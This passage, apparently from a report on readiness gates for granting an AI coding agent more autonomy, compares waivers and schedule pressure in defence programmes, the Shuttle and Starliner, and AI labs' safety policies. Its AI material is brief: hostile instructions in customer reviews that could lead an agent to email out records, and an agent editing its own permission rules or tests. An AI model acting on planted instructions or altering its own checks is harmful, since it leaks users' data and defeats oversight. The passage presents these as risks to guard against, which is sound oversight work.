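| Substitute a proven method | Engineers release urgent banners with the company's old template tool | The older method does the urgent part of the job well enough |
| Waive | Level 3 as requested, with the unmet criteria on record | Harm would be small and reversible, waiting would be expensive, and a named person accepts the risk |

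Narrower limits could make up for the missing changes, because a mistake in a caption does little harm, but they can't replace the missing drill, because captions rely on the same rollback tool as banners. Waiving the drill would also be hard to defend when running it takes an afternoon.

The delay is also manageable. At level 3, the engineers would review 20 of the 200 changes each week instead of all of them, which would save about 36 hours a week. Collecting the other 480 changes takes about two and a half weeks, so waiting means less than 90 extra hours of review. The main difficulty is that someone has already promised those hours to another project.

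Refusing to let a programme through a gate gets harder as spending on it grows. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling OCX, a control system for GPS satellites, only after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion, according to GAO. When a technology is merely late, GAO recommends removing it from the programme and developing it separately so that the rest can go ahead. The Defense Department agreed in 2026 to require this of its rapid programmes unless they start with mature technology.

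### What a fixed date does to the evidence

The Air Force is developing its Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile on the Defense Department's five-year rapid pathway. Officials told GAO they had "effectively zero margin" left, and they had already cut the planned test flights from seven to five. One serious failure would probably prevent them from completing even five. To protect the first flight's date, the programme concentrated almost entirely on work needed for that flight. It also tested some parts while engineers were still finishing the design, so a failed test could force a redesign.

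A fault that shows up on 20% of flights would have a 79% chance of appearing at least once in seven flights and a 67% chance in five. The programme considers at least three flights critical before the Air Force decides whether to buy the missile in fiscal year 2027, but the fault would have only a 49% chance of appearing in three.

The T-7, a jet for training pilots, entered production before most of its tests were complete. The Air Force approved production in April 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines*. Most development testing should finish two years later, and the lower-priority tests in May 2029. The programme planned to finish qualifying the escape system only after the production decision. GAO warns that so much overlap between testing and production often leads to extra cost and delay.

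The programme replied that pilots would otherwise keep flying a 60-year-old training aircraft, and that it would check verified criteria before buying each later batch. This defence is reasonable, because the old aircraft carries its own risks and buying in batches resembles promoting an agent in small steps. But the defence works only if the Air Force is willing to delay buying a later batch when a test goes badly.

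A programme can also keep a milestone's name and change what it involves. The Air Force had planned the first flight of Sentinel, its new nuclear missile, for March 2028, with a launch from an underground silo. It now plans to make the first five flights from a pad above ground, starting in 2027, and has moved the first silo launch to mid-2030, about two years later than planned. The programme wants to learn about the missile sooner, which is sensible, but a pad launch would now satisfy a gate that required only a "first flight", even though it provides much weaker evidence than a silo launch.

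Delivery dates can be misleading in the same way. GAO found that two major programmes had officially delayed their first delivery of a working capability by more than about a year, compared with six a year earlier. But eight other programmes had delayed events leading up to delivery, such as operational tests or production reviews. If those events slip while the delivery date stays the same, less time remains for testing or for fixing any problems found.

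The Army's augmented-reality headset shows the risk of buying equipment before testing it, though GAO does not blame a deadline. Soldiers disliked the first version in operational tests, and the Army skipped those tests for the second. It produced almost 10,000 headsets, which remain in storage because soldiers found them hard to wear and no better than their existing equipment.

Programmes can reverse such decisions. The Army changed its plans for assessing a new air-defence launcher, and a test official warned that the results might not represent real conditions. By November 2025 the programme had restored the original assessment conditions.

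### Starliner

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed test flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule could not move towards the station until four of them worked again. NASA published an independent investigation in February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

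The investigation supports the claim that schedule pressure played a part. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. SpaceQ (2026) quotes the investigators' conclusion that this "dictated a restrictive risk reduction initiative" and left people tired. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, also blamed more than 30 scheduled launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue," according to NASASpaceflight (2026).

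The Starliner investigators named three root causes: NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, weak systems engineering at Boeing, and a culture at NASA that wanted two companies able to carry crews. Schedule pressure was not one of them, but that culture created its own pressure to fly. Witnesses described a belief that managers could succeed only if Starliner launched, which would have been a problem even with plenty of time.

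Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first had shown that they might overheat beyond their qualified limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. The investigators found that this decision had misrepresented how serious the risk was.

After the capsule docked, some people felt that NASA had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Technical teams also said they had too little time to study the data. NASA still took the cautious option, bringing the capsule home empty and returning the astronauts months later on SpaceX's Crew Dragon, which had been carrying crews since 2020. During Starliner's descent another thruster failed, leaving only one for that direction of control. The investigators concluded that losing that one too would have killed a crew.

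NASA's wish for a second crew vehicle encouraged it to take risks with Starliner, but having two vehicles also meant it could bring the astronauts home in the proven one. Similarly, the coding company will find it easier to refuse its agent more autonomy if engineers can still release urgent changes themselves.

NASASpaceflight also reports that Boeing said it had made substantial progress on technical fixes and cultural change. Isaacman said NASA would fly no more crews on Starliner until it understood and corrected the causes. He also wanted to avoid setting "endless target launch dates". A hold should therefore last long enough to close the gap. If the coding company needs two and a half weeks of evidence, postponing the gate by three days at a time only recreates the schedule pressure at each new date.

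### Shortened testing at AI developers

Similar complaints have come from inside AI companies. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

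OpenAI's second reply could be right, because automated tests may do in a night what took people a month, which makes the number of days a poor measure of a test. But experts still need time to investigate strange results, and developers need time to fix the problems that the tests reveal. The GPT-4o case is more troubling because the launch date was set first, which makes it harder for any result to change the decision.

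### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026, Anthropic instead postponed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

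Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach had forced his company to pause training earlier in the year (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

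Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Without such work, a delay would accomplish little. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this wait at 60 to 90 days.

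The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the estimates, which are all medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
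| A 60–90 day wait from January 2027, for every improved model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

Lifland thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low. The estimate is far below six weeks, probably because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The comparison suggests that restricting what developers do with a finished model can slow progress more than delaying one training run.

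We can't tell from these figures whether the delay worked as a gate. Its main purpose was to make the next model safer and harder to steal, which it could do without postponing dangerous capabilities. To judge it, an outsider would need to know what standard Anthropic set and whether the company met it before training began. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was just a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a pretence, which is plausible but doesn't replace a check. Speaking to Fortune (2026) in September, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler had already asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc slowdowns.

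### The argument against waiting

The usual objection to waiting is that it lets a competitor get ahead. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. It therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

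Another comment on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the argument with numbers. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if a careful developer leads, but only 60% if someone else does. If the careful developer stops alone and loses the lead, that chance drops by 20 percentage points, so stopping looks like a bad choice.

The calculation assumes that nobody else reacts. Suppose instead that a developer's decision to stop has some probability q of persuading the others to slow down too, and that a joint slowdown raises the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping is then the better choice if

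0.95q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8

which requires q to be more than about 57%. All of these numbers are guesses, but they show where people disagree. Someone who thinks that rivals would ignore the gesture should oppose stopping alone, while someone who expects it to start an agreement might support it.

Lifland leans towards the second view. He wants a pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If negotiations failed and China raced ahead, he would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) rejects the bet. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He estimates that 14-day waits over six generations of models would gain only 84 days.

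Amodei's more modest reply to competitive pressure is that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices when job candidates cite those practices as their reason for joining. If so, a visible delay could improve other companies' behaviour without a treaty. However, his evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and a policy is much easier for a rival to copy than a six-week delay.

The coding company has a weaker case for rushing than any of these developers. A six-week delay would add about 216 hours of review. A competitor might publish banners faster by removing its own reviewers, but that would not make this company's agent safer to promote.

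### What an auditor can check

An auditor can check for schedule pressure by comparing the first test plan with what happened and putting the events in date order. This is easier than looking for a message ordering a team to ignore the evidence, which auditors rarely find.

| Warning sign | What to compare | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests dropped | The original plan with the tests that the team ran | Another test covered the same risk |
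| Criteria deferred | What the gate required at first with what the team now promises after promotion | The criterion applies only to a later level |
| A milestone redefined | The oldest definition with the current one | The team wants to find problems sooner |
| Steps slip but the final date does not | The days left for testing in each version of the schedule | The team has automated some tests |
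| The launch date sets the review date | When managers announced the launch and when they booked the review | A law or contract fixes the date |
| The report arrives after the decision | The times on the final report and the permission change | The decision authority already had every result that mattered |

One sign alone proves little, but several are much harder to explain, especially if every change made the gate easier to pass. The auditor should also ask what the decision authority would have done if the last test had failed. If nobody had reserved time to fix any fault it found or kept reviewers available, the company had probably made its decision before the test.

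### Safeguards

A minimum test period should start when the team delivers the version it wants to promote, and restart if the supplier replaces the model, even if that delays the gate. It should also require a minimum number of trials, since an agent could do very little in six weeks. Without that requirement, teams may treat the minimum period as all the testing they need.

The company should fix its criteria before testing begins and keep a dated copy outside the team's control. It can still correct a bad criterion or drop a redundant test, but whoever proposes the change should state which claim loses support, and the decision authority should approve the change before seeing the results it affects. For example, someone proposing to cut seven test flights to five would have to explain what the other two would have shown.

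"Hold" should be the default when evidence is missing. The permission system would keep the agent at level 1 until the head of engineering signs, so a missed meeting or a late report would leave its permissions unchanged. The team asking for promotion has to show that the agent is ready, so an engineer with doubts does not have to prove that it is dangerous. Each hold should list the missing evidence, the person who will collect it and the date of the next decision, because otherwise it can become a refusal that nobody has had to justify.

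The company also has to plan for a possible hold. It should keep the reviewers on the rota for at least three weeks after the planned gate, and other teams' plans should not count on the hours that level 3 would save until the agent has passed. On this Friday, the head of engineering should keep the reviewers where they are, run the drill, and decide once the other 480 changes are in.

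## Waivers, rule changes and ways around a gate

The head of engineering could have promoted the agent that Friday anyway and recorded a waiver for the missing rollback drill. One waiver might have done no harm, but a gate stops very little if the company grants waivers routinely, loosens a criterion whenever an agent fails it, or lets agents gain authority without going through the gate.

### Who may grant an exception

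Projects often reach a gate with technology below the required readiness level. Olechowski and colleagues studied seven organizations and found a formal procedure for letting such a project continue only at BP. The project has to submit a report to management, and 15 people, including engineers, independent verifiers and vice presidents, must sign it. The other six organizations probably made exceptions too, but without a procedure nobody could count them. NASA was one of the six, although it had long used formal waivers for safety requirements on the Space Shuttle.

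Requiring 15 signatures for a waiver discourages trivial requests. It also spreads responsibility, because the last person to sign can assume that the other 14 checked the details. Defense Department guidance leaves the decision to one official, which makes it clear who is responsible. But that official relies heavily on the project manager's plan for reducing the risk, and the project manager wants the waiver.

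### The Milestone B waiver

Until December 2024, the law on Milestone B, where the department commits money for full development, had its own waiver clause. The U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* (2016) let the decision authority waive a requirement only if the department would otherwise be "unable to meet critical national security objectives." The decision authority could not delegate this power and had to send Congress the reasons in writing within 30 days.

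In 2009 Congress added a yearly review, which continued until the programme met every requirement. Congress also ordered that budget documents state prominently that the programme had not yet met them all. This statement was a clever safeguard because every year it reminded the people who controlled the money.

The clause had weaknesses too. Waivers had no expiry date, and the law did not require extra limits on a programme while its waiver was in force. For some programmes, the yearly review could stop once the decision authority found that meeting the requirement was no longer practicable and took other steps to serve the requirement's purpose. A programme could therefore escape a requirement partly by continuing until it was no longer practicable to go back and meet it.

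In 2018 the Air Force's acquisition chief, Will Roper, approved waivers for two large programmes, the T-X training jet and the GPS III Follow-on satellites. According to Inside Defense, the waivers let both programmes skip design reviews and technical risk assessments normally required before Milestone B. The Air Force had announced the initial contracts that September, worth $9.2 billion to Boeing for the jet and up to $7.2 billion to Lockheed for the satellites.

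Skipping a review is riskier than proceeding after a poor result, because after a poor result managers at least know what to fix. The training jet, now called the T-7, entered production in 2026 with most of its tests unfinished. That does not show that the 2018 waiver caused its later problems, since the Air Force may have had good evidence from other sources.

### Challenger

The Space Shuttle is the best-documented case of waivers becoming routine. Its booster rockets were built in segments, and each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas in, the second as a backup for the first. For most Shuttle systems, NASA required that the mission could still end safely after a failure.

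In 1982 managers at NASA's Marshall centre accepted that the second O-ring in the Shuttle's booster joints might not seal once pressure had bent the joint open. The joint no longer met NASA's redundancy requirement, so NASA waived it in March 1983. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, officials processed the waiver outside the board that controlled programme requirements, although representatives of the board signed it. NASA gave final approval about a week before the sixth Shuttle flight. Interviews with two officials indicated that it did so to let the flight go ahead, but the official who signed the waiver denied any connection.

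The manager who handled the waiver at NASA's Johnson centre told the commission that he had expected the second ring to work except when the parts fitted together unusually badly. The waiver didn't mention this assumption. Some documents at Marshall and at Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, still described the joint as having a backup long after NASA had reclassified it.

A second series of waivers began in 1985. Engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that its first O-ring had never sealed. Hot gas had worn away 0.171 inches of it, although their model predicted at most 0.090 inches for a ring that sealed. The second ring had held but was also damaged.

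Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, responded in July with a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to believe it would not happen on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for every flight, six times before Challenger's last launch in January 1986 and again for that launch. The Presidential Commission heard that someone had written on the problem report, "constraint can be lifted by project manager."

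NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the manager of the whole Shuttle programme. But the Presidential Commission found that neither he nor the headquarters official above him knew about the constraint or the six waivers.

Each waiver had a technical justification. Mulloy said reviewers checked whether the latest damage was within their experience, and engineers had doubled the pressure of a leak test they thought would expose a faulty ring. But every safe return added to that experience, which made the next damaged ring seem acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the normalization of deviance. By the zero-failure rule, six flights without a disaster show only that the risk is below about 39% per flight, with 95% confidence.

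The constraint concerned a nozzle joint, but the joint that failed on Challenger connected two booster segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that if the engineers' analysis was wrong for one joint, it was suspect for the other. Enforcing the constraint would also have grounded Challenger, whichever joint was at fault. The waivers don't fully explain the accident, because managers also launched in unusually cold weather after Thiokol's engineers had objected.

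### Columbia

When Columbia launched on its last flight in 2003, the Shuttle had 1,672 waivers for accepted flaws in critical systems. That was twice as many as when Challenger exploded, according to a Florida Today count cited in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*.

A member of the accident board told Time that many of the waivers were legitimate and that every launch would have some. The number alone therefore does not show that the Shuttle had become twice as dangerous. The main danger of having so many waivers was probably that managers could easily miss the few that mattered. At ten minutes each, reading all 1,672 would take one person seven weeks. After the accident, NASA removed what Wayne Hale, the programme's deputy manager, called "clutter and out-of-date paperwork," so that managers could concentrate on real problems.

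The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) cites a 1988 review that found NASA's waiver decisions subjective, with few consistent criteria for approving or rejecting them. About a decade later, another team found deficiencies in how NASA tracked its waivers. Board member Stephen Turcotte, as quoted by Warwick, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board concluded that an independent engineering authority should be responsible for technical requirements and waivers.

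An organization can come to accept a danger without anyone signing a waiver. The Space Shuttle Columbia was lost after foam from its fuel tank damaged it, and managers had got used to foam strikes because earlier flights had survived them. The accident board did not blame the loss on the number of waivers.

### How small exceptions add up

Suppose the coding company's gate has ten criteria, and it waives each of them in 10% of promotions. If the waivers are independent, the share of promotions with at least one is

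1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

90% of promotions meet any given criterion, but only about a third meet all of them. Even if the company waived each criterion only 5% of the time, 40% of promotions would carry at least one waiver.

Waivers probably cluster in rushed projects. Clustering means that fewer promotions have waivers, but those that do have several each. In the extreme case, 90% of promotions meet every criterion and the other 10% meet none. The company should therefore track both how many promotions have waivers and how many waivers each one has.

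Several waivers together can be much riskier than each one looks alone. One manager might waive the automated tests because the monitoring is still there, while another waives the monitoring because the tests are still there. Anyone deciding on a waiver needs to see the others already in force.

### When Congress changed the rule

A company can also avoid waivers by relaxing the requirement. In December 2024 Congress removed the Milestone B waiver clause, along with most of the requirements the decision authority would have needed to waive. The table compares the 2016 text with the U.S. Code after that change.

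| | 2016 text | After December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology shown to work in a relevant environment | The decision authority certifies it, based on an independent review | The decision authority confirms that it considered this factor |
| Likelihood of success | The decision authority certifies a high likelihood that the programme will accomplish its mission | No certification |
| Unmet requirements | A waiver on national security grounds, with yearly reviews and a label in budget documents | No waiver needed to proceed after considering a factor |
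| Delegation | Forbidden for certifications and waivers | The ban is gone |
| Report to Congress within 15 days | A summary that identifies critical technologies not yet demonstrated | A written record of the decision, with an explanation if a committee asks |

The new law still makes one official accountable for ensuring that there is enough information to start full development and sound plans for reaching production. A sensible official could use the law's flexibility to approve a good programme with one harmless gap, without having to claim a national security emergency.

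The change makes it much harder for outsiders to spot a weak approval. Under the old law, Congress would have received a waiver and the reasons for it. Now the official may record only that they considered all the factors. Officials will issue no more waivers under this section, even if programmes start with less mature technology than before.

In December 2025 Congress removed another factor from the list, one concerning a military council's review of what the programme needed to do, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. That left 14 factors.

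### How AI developers revised their frameworks

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic kept some promises to delay, which depend on what its competitors are doing.

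Anthropic said the new version kept what had worked, improved the policy and made the company's decisions more transparent. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also told Business Insider of reasons that had little to do with safety testing, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Holden Karnofsky argued for the change. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thinks the original strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Mowshowitz treats the change as a question of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. He notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them.

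The disagreement is partly about what Anthropic originally promised. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, but had never said that it depended on other companies adopting similar ones. The commenter considered the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive." The criticism is fair, because the first version gave readers little reason to expect that the promise would depend on competitors, even if they could expect its details to change.

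Karnofsky's side is also right that a strict promise gives the public false reassurance if the company will abandon it as soon as it becomes hard to keep. A weaker promise that the company keeps may therefore be worth more.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. It keeps a dated list of past versions, with marked-up copies of most of the smaller revisions. This is good practice, but the list has no marked-up copy of version 3.0, where readers would have needed one most.

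OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. This is more open than quietly lowering a standard, but it still lets a less careful competitor influence OpenAI's safeguards.

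Google DeepMind made its framework stricter in at least one respect. It already required safety reviews before external launches, and in September 2025 it extended them to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

### Telling learning from erosion

A company should change its criteria when it learns that they are wrong. If the coding company finds that half its "critical failures" were badly cropped images, it should correct the definition, even though more agents will then pass. But a team with a failing agent can always find something wrong with a criterion. These checks help distinguish a justified correction from an excuse to let the agent pass.

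| What to check | Suggests learning | Suggests erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Someone proposed the change before knowing which agents it would help | An agent had just failed or was about to |
| Reason | New evidence about the harm or the accuracy of the test | The criterion is expensive, or competitors don't have one |
| Protection | Another control now covers the same harm | Nothing replaces the old control |
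| Approval | The person approving it gains nothing from a promotion | The team waiting for promotion approves its own change |

The company can also apply the old and new criteria to its past decisions. Suppose it reviews 30 promotion requests and the new criteria would change seven outcomes, all from refusal to approval. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all seven going that way would be 1 in 128. This shows that the new criteria are looser, but they aren't necessarily worse, because the old ones may have been too strict. To find out, the company could look at how the seven agents performed after they eventually passed. If several of them caused serious failures, refusing them earlier was probably right.

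By these standards, Anthropic's version 3.0 was mixed. The regular Risk Reports and the rules on outside review give outsiders more to examine than a bare promise to pause. But Anthropic dropped that promise because of competition, giving itself more freedom to go ahead. Competition affects how much a company loses by pausing, but not how dangerous a model is. That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research.

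The Milestone B change looks more like erosion of the gate. GAO had found for years that programmes were starting with immature technology, so the evidence favoured a stronger requirement. Congress may have wanted faster decisions, which is a legitimate aim, but deciding faster does not make the technology more mature.

### The rapid pathway

Programmes can also avoid a gate by taking a route that does not include it. By law, programmes on the Defense Department's five-year rapid pathway do not count as major defence acquisition programmes, however much they cost, so they can start without passing Milestone B. The department plans to spend at least $49 billion on the 23 current programmes in GAO's 2026 review.

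Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that GAO examined entered this pathway with immature technology, which GAO defined as TRL 6 or below. Some of it was only at TRL 3 or 4. Eleven programmes had not identified their critical technologies when they started. For one of these, the XM30 infantry fighting vehicle, the Army identified them seven years after putting it on the pathway, and several turned out to be immature.

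The department's policy is vague enough to permit this. It says the pathway is for technology mature enough to prototype or field within five years, and that programmes should not focus mainly on developing technology. But it also says programmes may use the pathway to help a capability mature, so a manager with unfinished technology can cite whichever part suits the programme.

Starting before the technology was mature has not made these programmes fast. In 2025 GAO reviewed seven former rapid programmes that had begun with immature technology, and none was ready for production or fielding when its time on the pathway ended. A project to replace the engines of the B-52 bomber started on the rapid pathway and is now expected to take 14 years to deliver a first usable capability. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter began with all its critical technologies at TRL 7 or higher and reached full production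 within five years.

The F-15EX is a new version of an existing aircraft, so it would probably have been quicker anyway. The pathway also does not avoid every later gate, because a prototype can move to the ordinary process when full development begins. By then, though, the department may have spent years and billions of dollars on the prototype, making it much harder to reject.

GAO gives a more sympathetic explanation, which is that programmes use the pathway this way because they have no other good way to mature technology enough for a larger programme to adopt it. GAO had found a similar funding gap in 1999. Closing the pathway to immature technology will work only if the department also provides somewhere else to develop it.

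The coding company could create the same problem by exempting pilots from the gate. If a team can call any project a pilot, its agent might be releasing changes to half the website a year later. A pilot needs limits on pages, permissions and duration, and the agent should lose its extra permissions on the end date unless it has passed the full gate.

### Permissions that grow one at a time

An agent can reach a higher autonomy level without anyone proposing a promotion. Suppose the coding agent begins the year at level 1. In February an engineer lets it restart the preview server. In March it gets permission to merge spelling corrections automatically. In May, during an outage, someone gives it access to the release command for an evening and forgets to revoke it. Each decision is small and most are reasonable, but by June the agent can release changes that nobody has read.

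Reviewing each permission separately also misses dangerous combinations. An agent that reads customer reviews may encounter hostile instructions, but it can do little harm if it has no sensitive data. Access to customer records may be safe if the agent reads only trusted text and cannot send anything out. If the agent can read both reviews and records and can also send email, hostile instructions in a review might lead it to send the records to a stranger. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five permissions to 105 pairs with 15.

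Operating limits can loosen in the same way. If the company raises a limit of 60 releases a day by 20% every quarter, the limit reaches 124 after a year. None of the increases looks like a promotion, but the agent can now make twice as many mistakes in a day. An agent can also easily avoid a limit on the size of a change if it can split a 400-line change into four changes of 100 lines.

The company should compare each proposed permission with what the decision authority approved at the last gate. If it compares only with last week's permissions, every step will look small. Any permission that lets the agent act outside its approved level should trigger a new gate, even if it takes one click to grant. Emergency permissions should expire automatically, because people who have just fixed an outage usually forget to revoke them.

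### Internal use

A release gate does not control what a developer does with a model beforehand. The developer's own staff may use the model for months to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. This internal use is less of a concern if the main danger is misuse by customers, because employees are fewer and easier to supervise. It is a much greater concern if the danger is that the model will sabotage its developer's work or accelerate AI research, since both can happen entirely inside the company.

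Google DeepMind addresses this gap by extending its reviews to large-scale internal use, and Anthropic does so with an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Rules for internal use still need a clear starting point, because use can grow gradually from a few researchers testing a model to a whole company relying on it, and there may be no launch date to prompt a review.

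The coding company has a similar gap if its gate covers only "customer-facing changes." Engineers might let the agent freely edit internal tools, including the script that builds the website and the program that rolls it back. A mistake in either could reach every customer, even if the agent never edits a web page. The gate should cover everything the agent can affect, directly or indirectly. If the agent can change its own permission rules or the tests it has to pass, the company should treat that as a request for a much higher level of autonomy.

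### A model waiver

Some waivers are still sensible. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a product on a Friday, and the coding company must add a safety notice to 150 web pages by Monday. The agent has passed every criterion for level 3 except one. All six engineers on the rota must have practised a rollback in the past three months, and two have not. Adding the notices by hand would take about 30 hours, while checking the agent's pages would take about five.

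| Part of the waiver | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Reason | Two of six engineers have not done the rollback drill, and the recall notice is due on Monday |
| Compensating limits | The agent may only insert wording that the legal team has approved; an engineer checks every page straight after release; the two engineers are never on duty alone |
| Owner | The head of engineering, who signs the waiver and answers for the result |
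| Expiry | Monday at 6 p.m., when the permission system returns the agent to level 1 |
| Independent copy | The head of internal audit, who does not report to engineering, receives it before the agent starts |
| Published count | The waiver appears in the next quarterly total, listed under the criterion it set aside |

The compensating limits should address the specific risk left by the unmet criterion. Here, nobody on duty could undo a bad page quickly, so a trained engineer has to be available. The stated reason for the waiver should also include any assumption behind the decision, which the 1983 Shuttle waiver did not do, so that someone can cancel the waiver if the assumption proves false.

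The independent copy would have helped at NASA, where one manager could impose a constraint and waive it seven times without his superiors knowing. The head of internal audit doesn't need to approve every waiver, because waiting for approval could take too long in an emergency. But auditors should be able to suspend a waiver and should check that it ends on time.

Renewals need a stricter rule, so that a temporary exception doesn't become permanent through a series of short extensions. The head of engineering could waive a criterion once for a particular agent, and a second waiver would need the chief executive's approval. After that, the agent would have to meet the criterion, or the company would have to change it openly.

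The published count should include requests and refusals as well as approvals. A company that grants every request probably isn't examining them closely, but a high refusal rate doesn't prove rigour either. America's aviation regulator rejected 73% of requests for operational waivers from its rules on small drones, but *Audit Reports* attributes this to difficulty getting enough information from applicants, communicating with them and handling the volume of requests. The coding company should therefore also publish the main reasons for refusals.

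An organization that runs a readiness gate should list every change to the gate's criteria alongside the waivers. Otherwise it could reduce the number of waivers to zero by removing the requirements that needed waiving, as Congress did with Milestone B.

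## Monitoring after promotion and withdrawing autonomy

Suppose the coding agent eventually meets every criterion, and the head of engineering promotes it to level 3 without a waiver. After the agent passes a later gate, the company extends level 3 to most of its website work and raises the daily limit, so the agent releases about 500 changes a week. Engineers read a random tenth of these changes after release. The company still has to decide how long it can rely on the tests behind those decisions, and what should lead it to withdraw level 3.

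### Why a pass expires

The coding agent's permission expires after 90 days. This falls within the one to six months that GAO's experts said a readiness rating stays valid, though they said so before agents like this one existed. A change can end the permission sooner, just as NASA lowers the rating of proven equipment when it is used in a new design and environment.

The company will know about some changes in advance, such as a new tool, but others are easy to miss. Shajari points out that an agent can change through its memory or the skills it learns on the job, not just through a new model or prompt. An agent that keeps notes on past tasks changes slightly every day, but no single note would prompt anyone to retest it.

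An expiry date also makes someone check for changes outside the agent, such as a failed security control. If the coding company starts selling medicines, a wrong word on a page could do far more harm, even if the agent makes no more mistakes than before.

### What to retest after a change

Retesting everything after every change would use up much of the time the agent saves. Shajari limits the work by separating changes that could affect the grounds for an agent's authority from those that re-evaluation shows do alter what the agent may do. A reworded instruction could affect those grounds, so the company should rerun the relevant tests. If the agent still passes, its permission can stay the same.

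| Change | What the company tests | What the agent may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| New underlying model | Everything, including shadow running and attempts to break the restrictions | The old model stays at level 3, and the new one starts at level 1 |
| Reworded instructions | Held-out requests, especially ones the agent should decline | Level 2 |
| New tool that only reads | Hostile text, and combinations with existing permissions | Level 3 without the tool |
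| New tool that can act | A full gate for the actions it allows | Level 3 without the tool |
| New data, such as customer reviews | Planted instructions, and attempts to leak the data | Level 3 without the data |
| New kind of task | A full gate for that task | Level 1 for that task |
| New rollback tool or page templates | Planted faults and an unannounced drill | Level 2 |
| No known change after 90 days | A fresh sample of live work, and a drill | Level 2 if nobody renews the permission |

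Retesting takes the most time when the model is replaced. With the corrections for similar requests and missed faults, a full test needs about 1,080 changes, which take 216 hours to check. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, retesting takes about 860 hours a year. Level 3 saves roughly 4,700 hours of review a year, so promotion is still worthwhile, but leaving retesting out of the business case would overstate the net savings by more than a fifth.

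The company can avoid a gap in service only if the old model stays available during the test. Before relying on the agent, the company should ask the supplier how much notice it gives of model changes and how long it keeps old versions running. If the supplier can switch models without notice, the permission system needs to detect the new version and return the agent to level 1.

### Rules for moving up and down

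Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose giving an agent a separate autonomy level for each skill. The agent first only observes a professional at work. It then drafts in isolation, drafts for approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. To leave the first stage it needs only a person's authorization. Each later promotion depends on the correction rate, the share of its recent outputs that a person had to correct:

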